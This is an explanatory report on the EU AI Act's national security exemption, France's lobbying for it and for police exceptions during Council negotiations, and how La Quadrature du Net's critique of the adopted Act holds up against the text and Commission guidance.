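# La Quadrature du Net, the EU AI Act's national security exemption and French lobbying for it

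## The association, the AI Act and the wording of the exemption

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) is a French association that defends digital rights. Since 2019 it has campaigned against the surveillance technology that French police forces and town halls buy. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. LQDN argues that the Act leaves states free to use much of the surveillance it was supposed to restrain. It considers the French government most responsible for this, because France pressed for wide exemptions while the member states negotiated the text.

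The argument concerns two separate parts of the Act. The national security exemption, in Article 2(3), takes certain uses of AI out of the Act altogether, so an intelligence service that relies on it has no conditions under the Act to meet. The law enforcement exceptions relax a ban or a duty but keep police AI inside the Act, and a police force that relies on one must still meet the conditions attached to it.

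### La Quadrature du Net

Five activists who had met in campaigns against a copyright law and software patents founded La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) as a collective in March 2008, according to its *History*. It became a declared association in 2013 and opened its membership in 2018. It is still small, with 18 members and nine employees at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Activity Report*. Its yearly budget is about €500,000, more than half of it from individual donations and the rest from foundations, according to its *About us* page. In 2025 the association lost a long-standing funder, the Open Society Foundations, and closed the year almost €50,000 short.

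LQDN goes to court, files requests for official documents and campaigns against bills in the French parliament. It challenged the town of Moirans over Briefcam, a program that analyses camera footage, and in December 2024 the administrative court of Grenoble annulled the town's decision to use it. A similar case against Marseille failed because the city's contract expired before the appeal court could rule. With 24 other organisations, LQDN is also suing the French family benefits agency over an algorithm that scores claimants.

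It does most of its work on policing through Technopolice, a campaign it launched with dozens of other organisations in September 2019 to document automated surveillance in French cities. The campaign's manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Technopolice*, lists trials of "intelligent" video surveillance in Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris, and microphones in Saint-Étienne that alert the police to suspicious noise. Local groups have since formed in Marseille, Montpellier, Brussels and elsewhere.

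In September 2022 the campaign brought a collective complaint against the Interior Minister before the CNIL, the French data protection authority. According to La Quadrature du Net's *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice* (2022), the complaint targeted the spread of street cameras, the central database of identity card and passport photographs, and a criminal records database of about 20 million files. LQDN says the police searched the criminal records database with facial recognition several hundred times a day. The complainants wanted the CNIL to end these systems, and the manifesto likewise calls for resistance to the technology as such. LQDN therefore judges the AI Act, which permits most AI and regulates some of it, as an organisation that wanted prohibition.

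### The making of the Act and its four risk levels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate and adopt laws, then had to agree on a text. The member states' ambassadors prepare the Council's positions for ministers in closed meetings known as Coreper, so outsiders seldom learn at the time which government asked for what.

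According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Negotiators for the two institutions and the Commission then worked out the final text in closed talks, known as a trilogue, and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The bans took effect six months later, in February 2025, and other parts were to follow in stages.

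The EU has since made one substantive amendment to the Act. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay for those uses as 16 months. The amended text of *Article 2* keeps the same wording on national security.

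The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next level is high-risk systems, which include much police AI. The Act allows these subject to duties such as risk management, record keeping and registration. It requires transparency for some other systems, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. It imposes no comparable duties on the rest, such as spam filters.

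The AI Act's rules for a surveillance tool depend largely on how the tool uses people's bodily features. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, either in real time or afterwards. Biometric categorisation uses the same kind of features to sort people into groups, such as by presumed religion or political opinion. Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) is software that analyses camera footage for events, behaviour or attributes, such as an abandoned bag, a person on the ground or a red jacket. AVS does not have to identify anyone, and the Act's rules on remote biometric identification do not apply where it makes no comparison with a database of known people.

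Article 5, which lists the banned practices, contains the best-known of the law enforcement exceptions. In the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of a few objectives:

- searching for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
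- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects of crimes on an annexed list, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, the police may begin first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. None of these conditions apply if the use falls under Article 2(3).

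### Article 2(3), clause by clause

The paragraph first says that the Act "does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law", meaning matters on which the EU has no power to legislate. This adds little by itself, since no EU regulation could apply there. It also does not define where the scope of Union law ends, which is for the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide.

The same sentence adds that the Act must not "in any event" affect the member states' competences concerning national security, "regardless of the type of entity" they entrust with the task. A private company that analyses data for an intelligence service would thus be in the same position as the service.

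The clause that matters most in practice exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security ends. It covers selling or supplying a system as well as using it, whether or not anyone has modified the system. The type of entity again makes no difference. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, but "in so far" widens it by allowing the same product to be exempt in one use and covered by the Act in another. A last clause exempts systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, when only their output is used there and exclusively for the same purposes.

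The European Commission's public guidance describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, but the exemption in the article is broader. If an intelligence service buys an ordinary commercial product, designed for shops or for the police, its use of that product for national security is exempt.

Recital 24 covers these combinations. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override the articles. If an army commissions a program to track vehicles from the air and later lends it to the police for criminal investigations, the Act applies to the police use, even if it is temporary, and the police must make sure that the program complies. If a company sells the program to both the army and the police, it must build the program to the Act's standards, although the army's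 use remains exempt. If an intelligence service takes up a product made for the police, the Act does not apply to that use.

So the exemption depends on the purpose of each use, not on where the software came from or who uses it. On paper, this limits the police, who cannot escape the Act by using a military tool. The exemption's reach also depends heavily on who decides what the purpose of a use is.

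The recital bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility" of the member states. The article also requires the Union to respect essential state functions, including maintaining law and order, but it reserves only national security to the member states. EU law can therefore regulate policing, as the AI Act does.

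### One camera system, several purposes

A railway station might have cameras and software that compares passing faces with a watchlist in real time. If the domestic intelligence service uses it to follow members of a cell preparing an attack on the country's institutions, the purpose is national security and the Act does not apply. The next day the police use the same software to look for a pickpocket. The Act applies to this use because its purpose is law enforcement, and the use is illegal because pickpocketing is not on the list of crimes for which Article 5 allows it.

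At the weekend there is a demonstration in front of the station, and the police want the software to pick out people who have caused trouble at earlier marches. The Act treats public order, the everyday prevention of disturbances, as part of law enforcement, which it defines to include "preventing threats to public security". The ban applies here too, unless the police are pursuing one of the objectives in Article 5.

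The government might then declare that the demonstrators belong to a movement that endangers the state, while using the same cameras and software on the same faces. If the declaration is right, the whole operation falls outside the Act; otherwise, it is a banned practice. The Act offers little help in deciding which applies, because its 68 definitions cover law enforcement but not national security.

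National security and police work overlap. Terrorism is a textbook threat to national security, but Article 5 also treats preventing a terrorist attack as police work, with conditions. The legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU law defines public security in much the same terms as national security, and that intelligence services and police increasingly work together. The member states also have no common definition of national security. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, Vogiatzoglou notes, the Commission and national authorities are responsible for ensuring that states apply the exemption strictly.

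### The Court of Justice's ruling of October 2020

The nearest thing to an EU definition of national security comes from a case that LQDN brought years before the AI Act. LQDN and allied groups had challenged French surveillance rules before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Among other things, the rules required telephone and internet companies to store traffic data (who contacted whom, and when) and location data for all their customers, whether or not they were suspected of anything. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this. The Court answered on 6 October 2020 in Joined Cases C-511/18 and C-512/18, together with a Belgian case, and ruled on a British case the same day.

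The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applies to national laws that order communications companies to store data or hand it to an intelligence service, even for national security. Several governments had argued that the directive could not apply because the rules served national security, which was the states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2). The Court rejected this argument because the directive governs how communications companies handle their customers' data, and such laws regulate the same activity. The directive excludes only what the state does by itself, without imposing duties on private companies.

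The Court held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate data retention as a preventive measure. But a state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, which it can extend if the threat persists. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the order. The state may also have all users' data analysed automatically under the same conditions. The Court permitted less to fight serious crime, chiefly retention targeted at certain places or groups of people.

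LQDN's victory was thus partial. *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU*, an assessment on the site of the civil liberties group Statewatch, described the French and Belgian judgment as a complex victory for law enforcement and a major step back from the Court's earlier case law. It described the British judgment, which barred the bulk transfer of data to intelligence agencies, as an easy win for privacy.

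Because national security could now justify measures that ordinary crime could not, the Court had to define it. The Verfassungsblog article quotes its definition, under which national security is a state's chief interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of tensions and disturbances, "even of a serious nature", and from the risk of serious crime. By that standard, a violent demonstration is normally a matter of public security, and a government that wanted to treat it as a matter of national security would have to show that it posed a threat of the kind the Court described.

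The part of the ruling most relevant to Article 2(3) concerns private companies. The Court treated their involvement as a reason to apply EU law, whereas the AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, and some lawyers see a conflict. According to Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article, member states first responded to the ruling in 2021 by trying to add a broad exception, covering both public and private bodies, to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. Article 2(3) of the 2024 Act repeats that provision almost word for word.

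## What France asked for, 2021 to 2023, and how it became known

Most of what the public knows about France's demands comes from reporting published on 22 January 2025 by the cross-border newsroom Investigate Europe, the French investigative outlet Disclose and seven other partners. The reporting drew on more than 100 internal documents from Coreper, the closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) also drew on interviews with people who had taken part in the negotiations, several of them anonymous. The French government did not answer the reporters' questions before publication.

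In January 2022 the Council released some of the written comments that governments had sent in during the first months of negotiation. These older comments matter because they predate the new clause on national security.

### How national security entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention national security, which the Commission considered outside the regulation's scope anyway. Many governments did not want to rely on that interpretation.

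Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, so it chaired the talks among governments and drafted the compromise texts. In October it asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles. The Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contains the replies of 17 governments. Eight of them explicitly asked for a national security exemption: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

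Most of them pointed to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The Czech government also gave a practical reason. It read the proposal as exempting software that an intelligence service built itself but requiring any software the service bought on the market to comply with the Act, and it called this unacceptable.

Sweden cited the Court of Justice's rulings of October 2020, including the one in LQDN's case, and concluded that Article 4(2) alone might not keep national security measures out of reach of EU law. It therefore proposed an express clause, modelled on the Council's draft ePrivacy Regulation, that would apply "regardless of whether it is a state actor or non-state actor" using the system. Denmark proposed similar wording. These two drafts are the closest in the paper to the clause that the EU eventually adopted, so LQDN's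 partial victory in court helped to prompt the exemption it now attacks.

France shared the Swedish worry. It wrote that "several institutions" feared the Court would interpret the matter differently if the regulation did not mention it, and it proposed a recital making the Act "without prejudice" to Article 4(2). Other French proposals went beyond national security. France wanted a recital saying that the EU should allow justified, proportionate and controlled uses of AI for public security, and another to stop the transparency duties from forcing anyone to publish secret information. It also wanted the text to say that prisons are not publicly accessible places, so that the ban on real-time remote biometric identification would not apply there.

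This evidence is incomplete because the Council blacked out an entry on Article 2(3) itself, between Spain's and Sweden's. The paper lists governments in a fixed order, so the entry is probably France's, and France may have asked for more than the readable parts show. But France was one of at least nine governments that raised the point that autumn, and nothing in the released text shows that France wrote the clause.

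A few governments wanted tighter limits instead. Portugal wanted the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority to include intelligence agencies, so that these agencies could not be used to get around the ban on real-time identification. Malta objected even to the military exemption and wanted any exemption to depend on a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment.

Slovenia sided with the larger group. It put national security into its compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), and described this as the main change to the Act's scope. Campaigners quickly noticed the change, and *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, an update from the European digital rights network EDRi, treated it as part of a trend towards "increasing loopholes" for national security.

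### November 2022: "at all costs"

France held the presidency for the first half of 2022 and drafted its own compromise texts. In March 2023 the European affairs committee of the French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, described changes made under that presidency, including softer requirements for training data and a new design for the schemes in which companies test products under supervision. The committee did not connect the French presidency with the national security clause.

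By November 2022 the Council had widened its draft exemption. The Sénat committee explained that governments had dropped the condition that a system be "exclusively" military, because so many military systems also have civilian uses. The draft also named defence and national security.

On 18 November 2022, the ambassadors met to settle the Council's position. According to the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors approved the position that day with the exemption in it, and ministers confirmed it in December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemption to the will of "a number of Member States".

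The word "maintained" in the French statement matters because the Council's own text had by then covered national security for a year. France was defending an existing clause, presumably with the coming negotiations with the Parliament in mind. Maggiore and colleagues present the statement as a demand to extend a purely military exemption to all authorities, which fits the Commission's 2021 proposal but not the Council's text.

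At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden supported the French position. Together with the governments that had asked for an exemption in writing in 2021, this puts 15 of the 27 member states, including France, on record in favour of one.

This is hard to reconcile with a source's statement, published by Disclose, that France was the only country to have asked for "this total exclusion". The left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis quoted the statement in *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a question he put to the government in January 2025. If the source meant the national security exemption, the statement is wrong. Bernalicis took it to mean the exclusion of everything to do with maintaining public order, which would be a much larger demand. France may have made that demand alone, but none of the French interventions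 that Maggiore and colleagues quote goes that far.

### The argument in France before the deal

The accusation against France was public well before the leak. In *La France doit expliquer pourquoi elle veut affaiblir l’encadrement de l’usage* (2023), a statement of 25 October, the French human rights league LDH said that France was leading efforts to create loopholes and wanted to exclude uses by the interior and defence ministries in particular. LDH asked the government to publish its negotiating position and hold a public debate. It admitted that complete and corroborated information was hard to get because the negotiations were held behind closed doors. The minutes later confirmed the general accusation, but not the suggestion that France was leading the effort.

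Campaigners also wrote open letters that autumn. One of them, LDH's *La loi sur l’intelligence artificielle doit protéger l’Etat de droit*, argued from the rule of law and demanded that there be "no blanket national security exemption". It also objected to a change that let companies and public authorities decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive field, such as policing, was not high-risk. The letter warned that if the provider opted out, the police force using the system would also escape its duties. LQDN signed an open letter dated 8 December 2023, when the final round of negotiations was already under way.

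French parliamentarians mostly took the government's side. The Sénat committee "fully" supported the exclusion of defence and national security, and wanted lighter rules for the police. Its main argument was that criminals could learn from a public register which systems the police used and how to defeat them. The senators were willing to require a high degree of openness towards parliament and supervisory bodies instead. But they also wanted a general ban on software that uses bodily features to sort people into sensitive groups, such as by ethnic origin, a stricter position than the government's turned out to be.

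Constance Le Grip, a deputy in President Macron's party, made the case for police use in the National Assembly, where she presented a draft opinion on the Act on 15 November 2023. In *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, Le Grip (2023) supported excluding military and national defence uses from the Act and argued that the security services needed room to use AI, under the control of the courts. Real-time identification would be limited to a short list of purposes. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, proposed an amendment to delete the paragraph on police use, arguing that such tools lead to generalised surveillance and do not work well. The committee rejected it.

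Le Grip's argument is a reasonable defence of the exception for real-time identification by police, which requires authorisation, but not of the national security exemption, which has no such requirement.

### November 2023: the police exceptions

As the negotiations neared their end, the Council and the Parliament had still not agreed on prohibitions, law enforcement and national security. The French interventions from these weeks mostly concern the police.

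On 15 November, the day of Le Grip's presentation, the French delegation warned a meeting of ambassadors in Coreper that companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies. This economic argument for looser rules assumed that surveillance companies would leave Europe if they could not sell to customers there. Maggiore and colleagues do not quote any evidence that France offered for this assumption.

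The most controversial document is a note on the proposed ban on biometric categorisation, which the French government sent to the Council on 24 November. France called it "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" by signs of a religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge or an accessory. This would apply only to a person "involved in violent extremism" or presenting a terrorist risk.

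Bernalicis left this condition out when he quoted the note in the Assembly, and without it France sounds as if it wanted permission to search for anyone with a political opinion. With it, the request is narrower but still troubling. The condition limits whom the police may look for, but software that looks for a badge has to examine everyone who passes the camera, and it will pick out peaceful supporters of a cause along with the suspect.

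Later that month, France joined Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Hungary, Italy and Latvia in asking for a longer list of crimes for which police could use real-time facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban. On 29 November Denmark said a ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also criticised extending prohibitions to the police. Spain, which held the presidency, had already defended predictive policing, the use of software to estimate who is likely to commit a crime.

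Some of these governments had changed their positions considerably. In 2021 Slovakia had suggested a temporary ban on real-time identification by police and had also wanted to restrict biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Portugal had been the most worried about loopholes for intelligence agencies. Others had wanted broad exceptions from the start. In the 2021 comments, the Czech Republic proposed allowing real-time identification in places such as airports to prevent crime, and Spain proposed allowing it at summits and major sporting events. France's only readable comment on the exceptions was that its experts were still working on one of them.

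### How much of the result was France's doing

The minutes are good evidence of what France asked for and when, but much weaker evidence that France caused the final wording, because they do not record why other governments agreed or what the Parliament received in return. The public has also seen only a selection of short quotations from a large set of documents.

The timing suggests that French lobbying alone does not explain the national security exemption. The clause was in the Council's text a year before the first French intervention that the investigation quotes, and governments had other reasons to want it. According to Le Grip, the Council's 2022 position was unanimous. An anonymous source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exemption was "one of the toughest and we lost it", which is as consistent with a united Council as with a dominant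 France. The adopted article also restores the word "exclusively", which governments had removed by 2022, so the exemption is somewhat narrower than the one France had insisted on.

The case for French influence is stronger on biometric categorisation. The adopted Act includes an exception for the police, and the French note arrived about two weeks before the deal. Maggiore and colleagues call France "a driving force" on this point. But several other governments were resisting bans on police use in the same week, so the exception might well have survived without the note.

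France and its allies got less than some of them wanted on real-time facial recognition. The final list has 16 crimes, and several governments had asked for dozens more. The investigation does not give the list's length before the late November meeting, so it is impossible to tell whether the French request added anything.

According to one participant, the final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators worked through the night and reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning. In such conditions, a government's influence depends on what the presidency thinks the Council will accept, and a large member state that has insisted on a point for a year is hard to ignore. France therefore plausibly had more influence than its single voice among 27 would suggest, though the minutes cannot show how much more.

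### The government's reply

In the National Assembly a week after the leak, Bernalicis asked the government about the reports, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for Europe and foreign affairs, replied. Barrot did not dispute the documents. He confirmed that France had opposed parts of the Act and asked for exemptions, "as we do systematically", and gave two reasons.

Barrot argued that parts of the regulation would have prevented France and Europe from developing their own tools and left them dependent on American and Chinese ones. He also argued that national security belongs to the member states and that France could not accept EU institutions making rules for it. He invoked subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job adequately themselves, and described France as a lookout that speaks up whenever the Commission strays into national territory.

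The constitutional argument is consistent with what France wrote in 2021, and other governments made it too. Nobody denies that national security is a matter for the states, but the argument assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether EU law may still bind the private companies that help them. The Court of Justice had held in 2020 that it may. France knew this, since it cited the Court's likely interpretation in its own comments as the reason it wanted an express clause.

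Barrot's argument also covers only half of what France had asked for. National competence over national security cannot justify the note on badges or the longer list of crimes, which concerned the police. His industrial argument, which resembles the warning about relocation, might apply there. But it is a reason to spare companies some costs, and it does little to justify letting the police search by religion or opinion. When Bernalicis objected that the state was now free to do what the Act classed as an unacceptable risk, Barrot answered "No!", and the exchange ended when the deputy's time ran out.

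Bernalicis tried again with a written question, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, published on 20 May 2025. He asked which companies had helped prepare the French position and what the government intended to do with facial recognition. He had received no answer by July 2025.

### The charge of a double game

Félix Tréguer, a researcher and member of LQDN, accused the government of saying one thing in Paris and another in Brussels. His essay *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*, published on LQDN's site in 2025, cites the debates on the bill for the Paris Olympics, which introduced a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. He writes that the sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, told parliament in late 2022 that the bill did not provide for any biometric identification system and that the government did not want one, "either now or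 in the future". At the same time, according to Tréguer, France was leading the negotiations in Brussels and pressing other states to spare the police.

The charge is weak for 2022. France was no longer chairing the talks when it made its statement of 18 November, which was about who may regulate national security. A government can insist on its authority over national security without planning to use facial recognition.

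The events of November 2023 support it better. France was then asking for more crimes to qualify for real-time facial recognition, the kind of technology the minister had disowned. The government could reply that the Act's exceptions do not authorise anything by themselves. A state must first pass a national law to use them, and France had not done so. But France was still keeping the option open, after the minister had told parliament that the government had ruled it out for the future.

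France did not correct that impression when the Council adopted the Act in May 2024. Its official statement, in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dealt with innovation, copyright and the burden on companies, and did not mention the police or national security. On the same occasion, Austria publicly objected that the exceptions for real-time identification went too far. The French public could not read what its government had asked for until the leak eight months later.

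## LQDN's reading of the adopted Act, and how it holds up

La Quadrature du Net's *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* appeared on 22 May 2024, the day after the Council adopted the Act. It argues that the Act seems to permit every form of police AI that the Technopolice campaign opposes. LQDN expected that, at most, some of these systems would count as high-risk and be subject to documentation and risk management requirements.

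"Every form" is too strong, because the Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or camera footage. But most of the gaps LQDN describes are real. Its analysis is weakest where it leaves out the conditions attached to an exception.

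The best available check on LQDN's reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission wants national authorities to apply the bans.

### Live facial recognition

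LQDN argues that the exceptions in Article 5(1)(h) drastically reduce the ban on real-time remote biometric identification. It describes the three permitted aims accurately. The aim of finding suspects covers only the 16 crimes listed in Annex II:

- terrorism, sabotage, hijacking of aircraft or ships, and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court;
- trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs and nuclear material;
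- murder or grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, and sexual exploitation of children;
- organised or armed robbery, environmental crime, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others.

Some of the offences listed in Annex II are broad. The annex does not define sabotage or environmental crime, so national criminal law will largely decide whether it covers, for example, activists who damage a pipeline.

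LQDN does not mention that the police can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law permitting this. The law must regulate how the police obtain authorisation. A member state may permit all three aims, some of them or none, and Article 5(5) also allows it to set stricter rules than the Act. Maggiore and colleagues omitted this too when they reported that police could use facial recognition for the 16 crimes from 2 February 2025. The ban took effect on that date, and it remains complete in any country that has not passed such a law.

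Where a national law exists, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, within limits of time and place. They need the prior authorisation, impact assessment and registration already described, and they must notify the supervisory authorities of each use.

The European Commission illustrates the difference with the example of a city festival. Police may not scan everyone at the entrances for people on a general watchlist. If they have a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking, and reason to believe that he will attend, they may be able to scan the crowd for him. The Act restricts when police may scan a crowd and whom they may look for. But the software has to read every passing face in both cases, so an authorised search for one person can still involve scanning thousands of others.

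LQDN also predicted that governments would extend the exceptions to new situations. At EU level they have not done so yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the three aims and the list of crimes unchanged. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

LQDN overestimated the ban's scope in one respect. It thought the ban seemed to cover many uses of AVS, but most of these do not compare people with a database and so do not count as identification. The ban also applies only to the use of live identification by or for the police, so companies may still build and sell such systems under the rules for high-risk AI.

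### Identification from recorded footage

LQDN points out that the police can avoid the ban on real-time identification by identifying people later, and the Commission's guidelines confirm this. Under the guidelines, a system that checks visitors as they enter a concert works in real time, but police who record the entrance and run the software after an incident are outside the ban. The Act does not set a minimum delay, but the Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place.

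LQDN does not discuss the rules that still apply to later identification. Under Article 26(10), police who use it to search for a suspect or a convicted person must obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Each use must be necessary for investigating a specific offence. The police may not search footage in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and they may not take a decision that harms someone based solely on the software's result.

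Under a large exception, the police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. This probably covers one of the most common uses of facial recognition, in which an officer searches a police database to put a name to a picture of an unknown offender.

The safeguards also do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market before that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly. Until the safeguards apply, the main EU limit on searching recorded footage is the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. So although LQDN's account of the Act is incomplete here, it describes the present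 situation fairly well.

### Sorting people by race, religion or opinion

LQDN's most serious mistake is to quote the ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) as if it were the exception to that ban. It says the exception allows police to use computer vision to infer people's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs or sexual orientation, and calls the exception "shocking".

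The exception has two parts. The first permits the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. The second permits the "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, the second part does not limit what the police may infer, so LQDN's conclusion could be right even though its quotation does not support it. Maggiore and colleagues read the exception the same way.

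The European Commission reads the exception more narrowly than LQDN does. Recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, and the Commission's guidelines add the example of police sorting seized images of child abuse by the victims' age or scars to help identify the victims. The Commission also points out that the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits profiling that discriminates by race, religion or political opinion. However, the Commission treats the exception as one for labelling and filtering, and never explains in the guidelines what the separate wording on categorising adds.

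The Commission's reading is probably better, because the literal reading would exempt the police almost entirely from a ban meant to protect human dignity. But the drafting is poor enough that a government could argue for the literal reading, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

Even on the narrow reading, the ban leaves the police considerable freedom. The Commission considers that it covers deducing race from a voice, but not sorting people by skin colour. The Commission also excludes clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", from biometric categorisation. Software that picks out headscarves or political badges in a crowd would therefore fall outside this ban, whoever used it. France asked the Council in November 2023 to preserve searches of the second kind, but on the Commission's interpretation it did not need the police exception for them. LQDN missed this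 gap, which is easier to exploit than the one it described.

### The register, the self-assessment filter and predictive policing

LQDN is right that the public will learn little about police AI from the EU register of high-risk systems. Under Article 49(4), law enforcement and immigration authorities must register their systems, but in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. Their entries also omit the impact assessment summary that other public bodies must provide. The police still have to carry out the assessment, so a supervisor can check it, but a journalist or an association cannot.

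LQDN also objects to the filter in Article 6(3), which lets a company decide that its product is not high-risk even though it is used in a listed field such as policing. The company can rely on the filter if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects deviations from earlier decisions or prepares an assessment. A program that sorts case files might qualify. LQDN describes a further exemption for any system that poses no significant risk, but the Act applies that test only to systems in one of these four situations. LQDN also omits that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a program that scores suspects cannot use the filter.

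The objection to self-assessment still has force. Maggiore and colleagues obtained a working document in which the European Parliament's own legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". A company that uses the filter must document its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask for the documents. The European Union kept these duties in 2026 but shortened the registration form. Here too, entries for police products go in the closed section.

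LQDN was more cautious about predictive policing by area, writing that such systems seem to escape the high-risk category. This is probably right, because the police uses listed in Annex III involve assessing people or evidence, and none mentions places. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban on predicting individual crime does not cover scoring neighbourhoods for burglary or knife crime, or microphones that locate gunshots. If the police then use a neighbourhood's score to profile someone who lives there, the system counts as assessing a person and the ban may apply. The guidelines do not address whether purely geographical systems are high-risk.

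### How far Article 2(3) reaches

LQDN says Article 2(3) frees intelligence agencies and the military "from all constraints". It quotes the exemption without the word "exclusively". It also places the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(3), but that exemption is in Article 2(6) and covers only systems developed and put into service solely for research.

LQDN fears that researchers will be able to innovate at will. The Act largely leaves them free to do so inside a laboratory, but its separate exemption for testing products before they reach the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a town that wants to try out facial recognition on volunteers during carnival must follow the Act's rules on remote biometric identification or use one of the Act's supervised testing schemes.

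LQDN describes the AI Act's treatment of national security correctly, but it is wrong about the law as a whole. The Commission accepts that the Act does not apply even to a private operator running live facial recognition, if an intelligence service has instructed it to do so for national security. But the Commission does not count some activities as national security, including road safety and the administration of justice, and it treats EU agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex as subject to the Act.

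Plixavra Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing on Verfassungsblog that the exemption itself conflicts with the Court's case law. Under the 2020 ruling, EU law still applies when a state involves private companies, but Article 2(3) exempts those companies too. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law on this point should prevail over the AI Act because it forms part of primary law.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a directive on electronic communications that already regulated the companies concerned. The EU legislature has no general obligation to regulate AI, so a government could reply that the legislature was free to leave some uses out of a new regulation. To succeed, the challenger would have to persuade the Court that its distinction between states and companies follows from the treaties and not only from the wording of that directive.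 Vogiatzoglou writes only that the provision "arguably" contradicts the case law.

The argument is stronger on a narrower point, that the AI Act's exemptions do not exempt anyone from other EU laws. Recital 10, in the European Union's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), leaves data protection law and the powers of the authorities that enforce it unchanged. Data protection law has its own exception for national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 ruling limits this to purely governmental activity. If a telephone company or a police force originally collected the data, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security.

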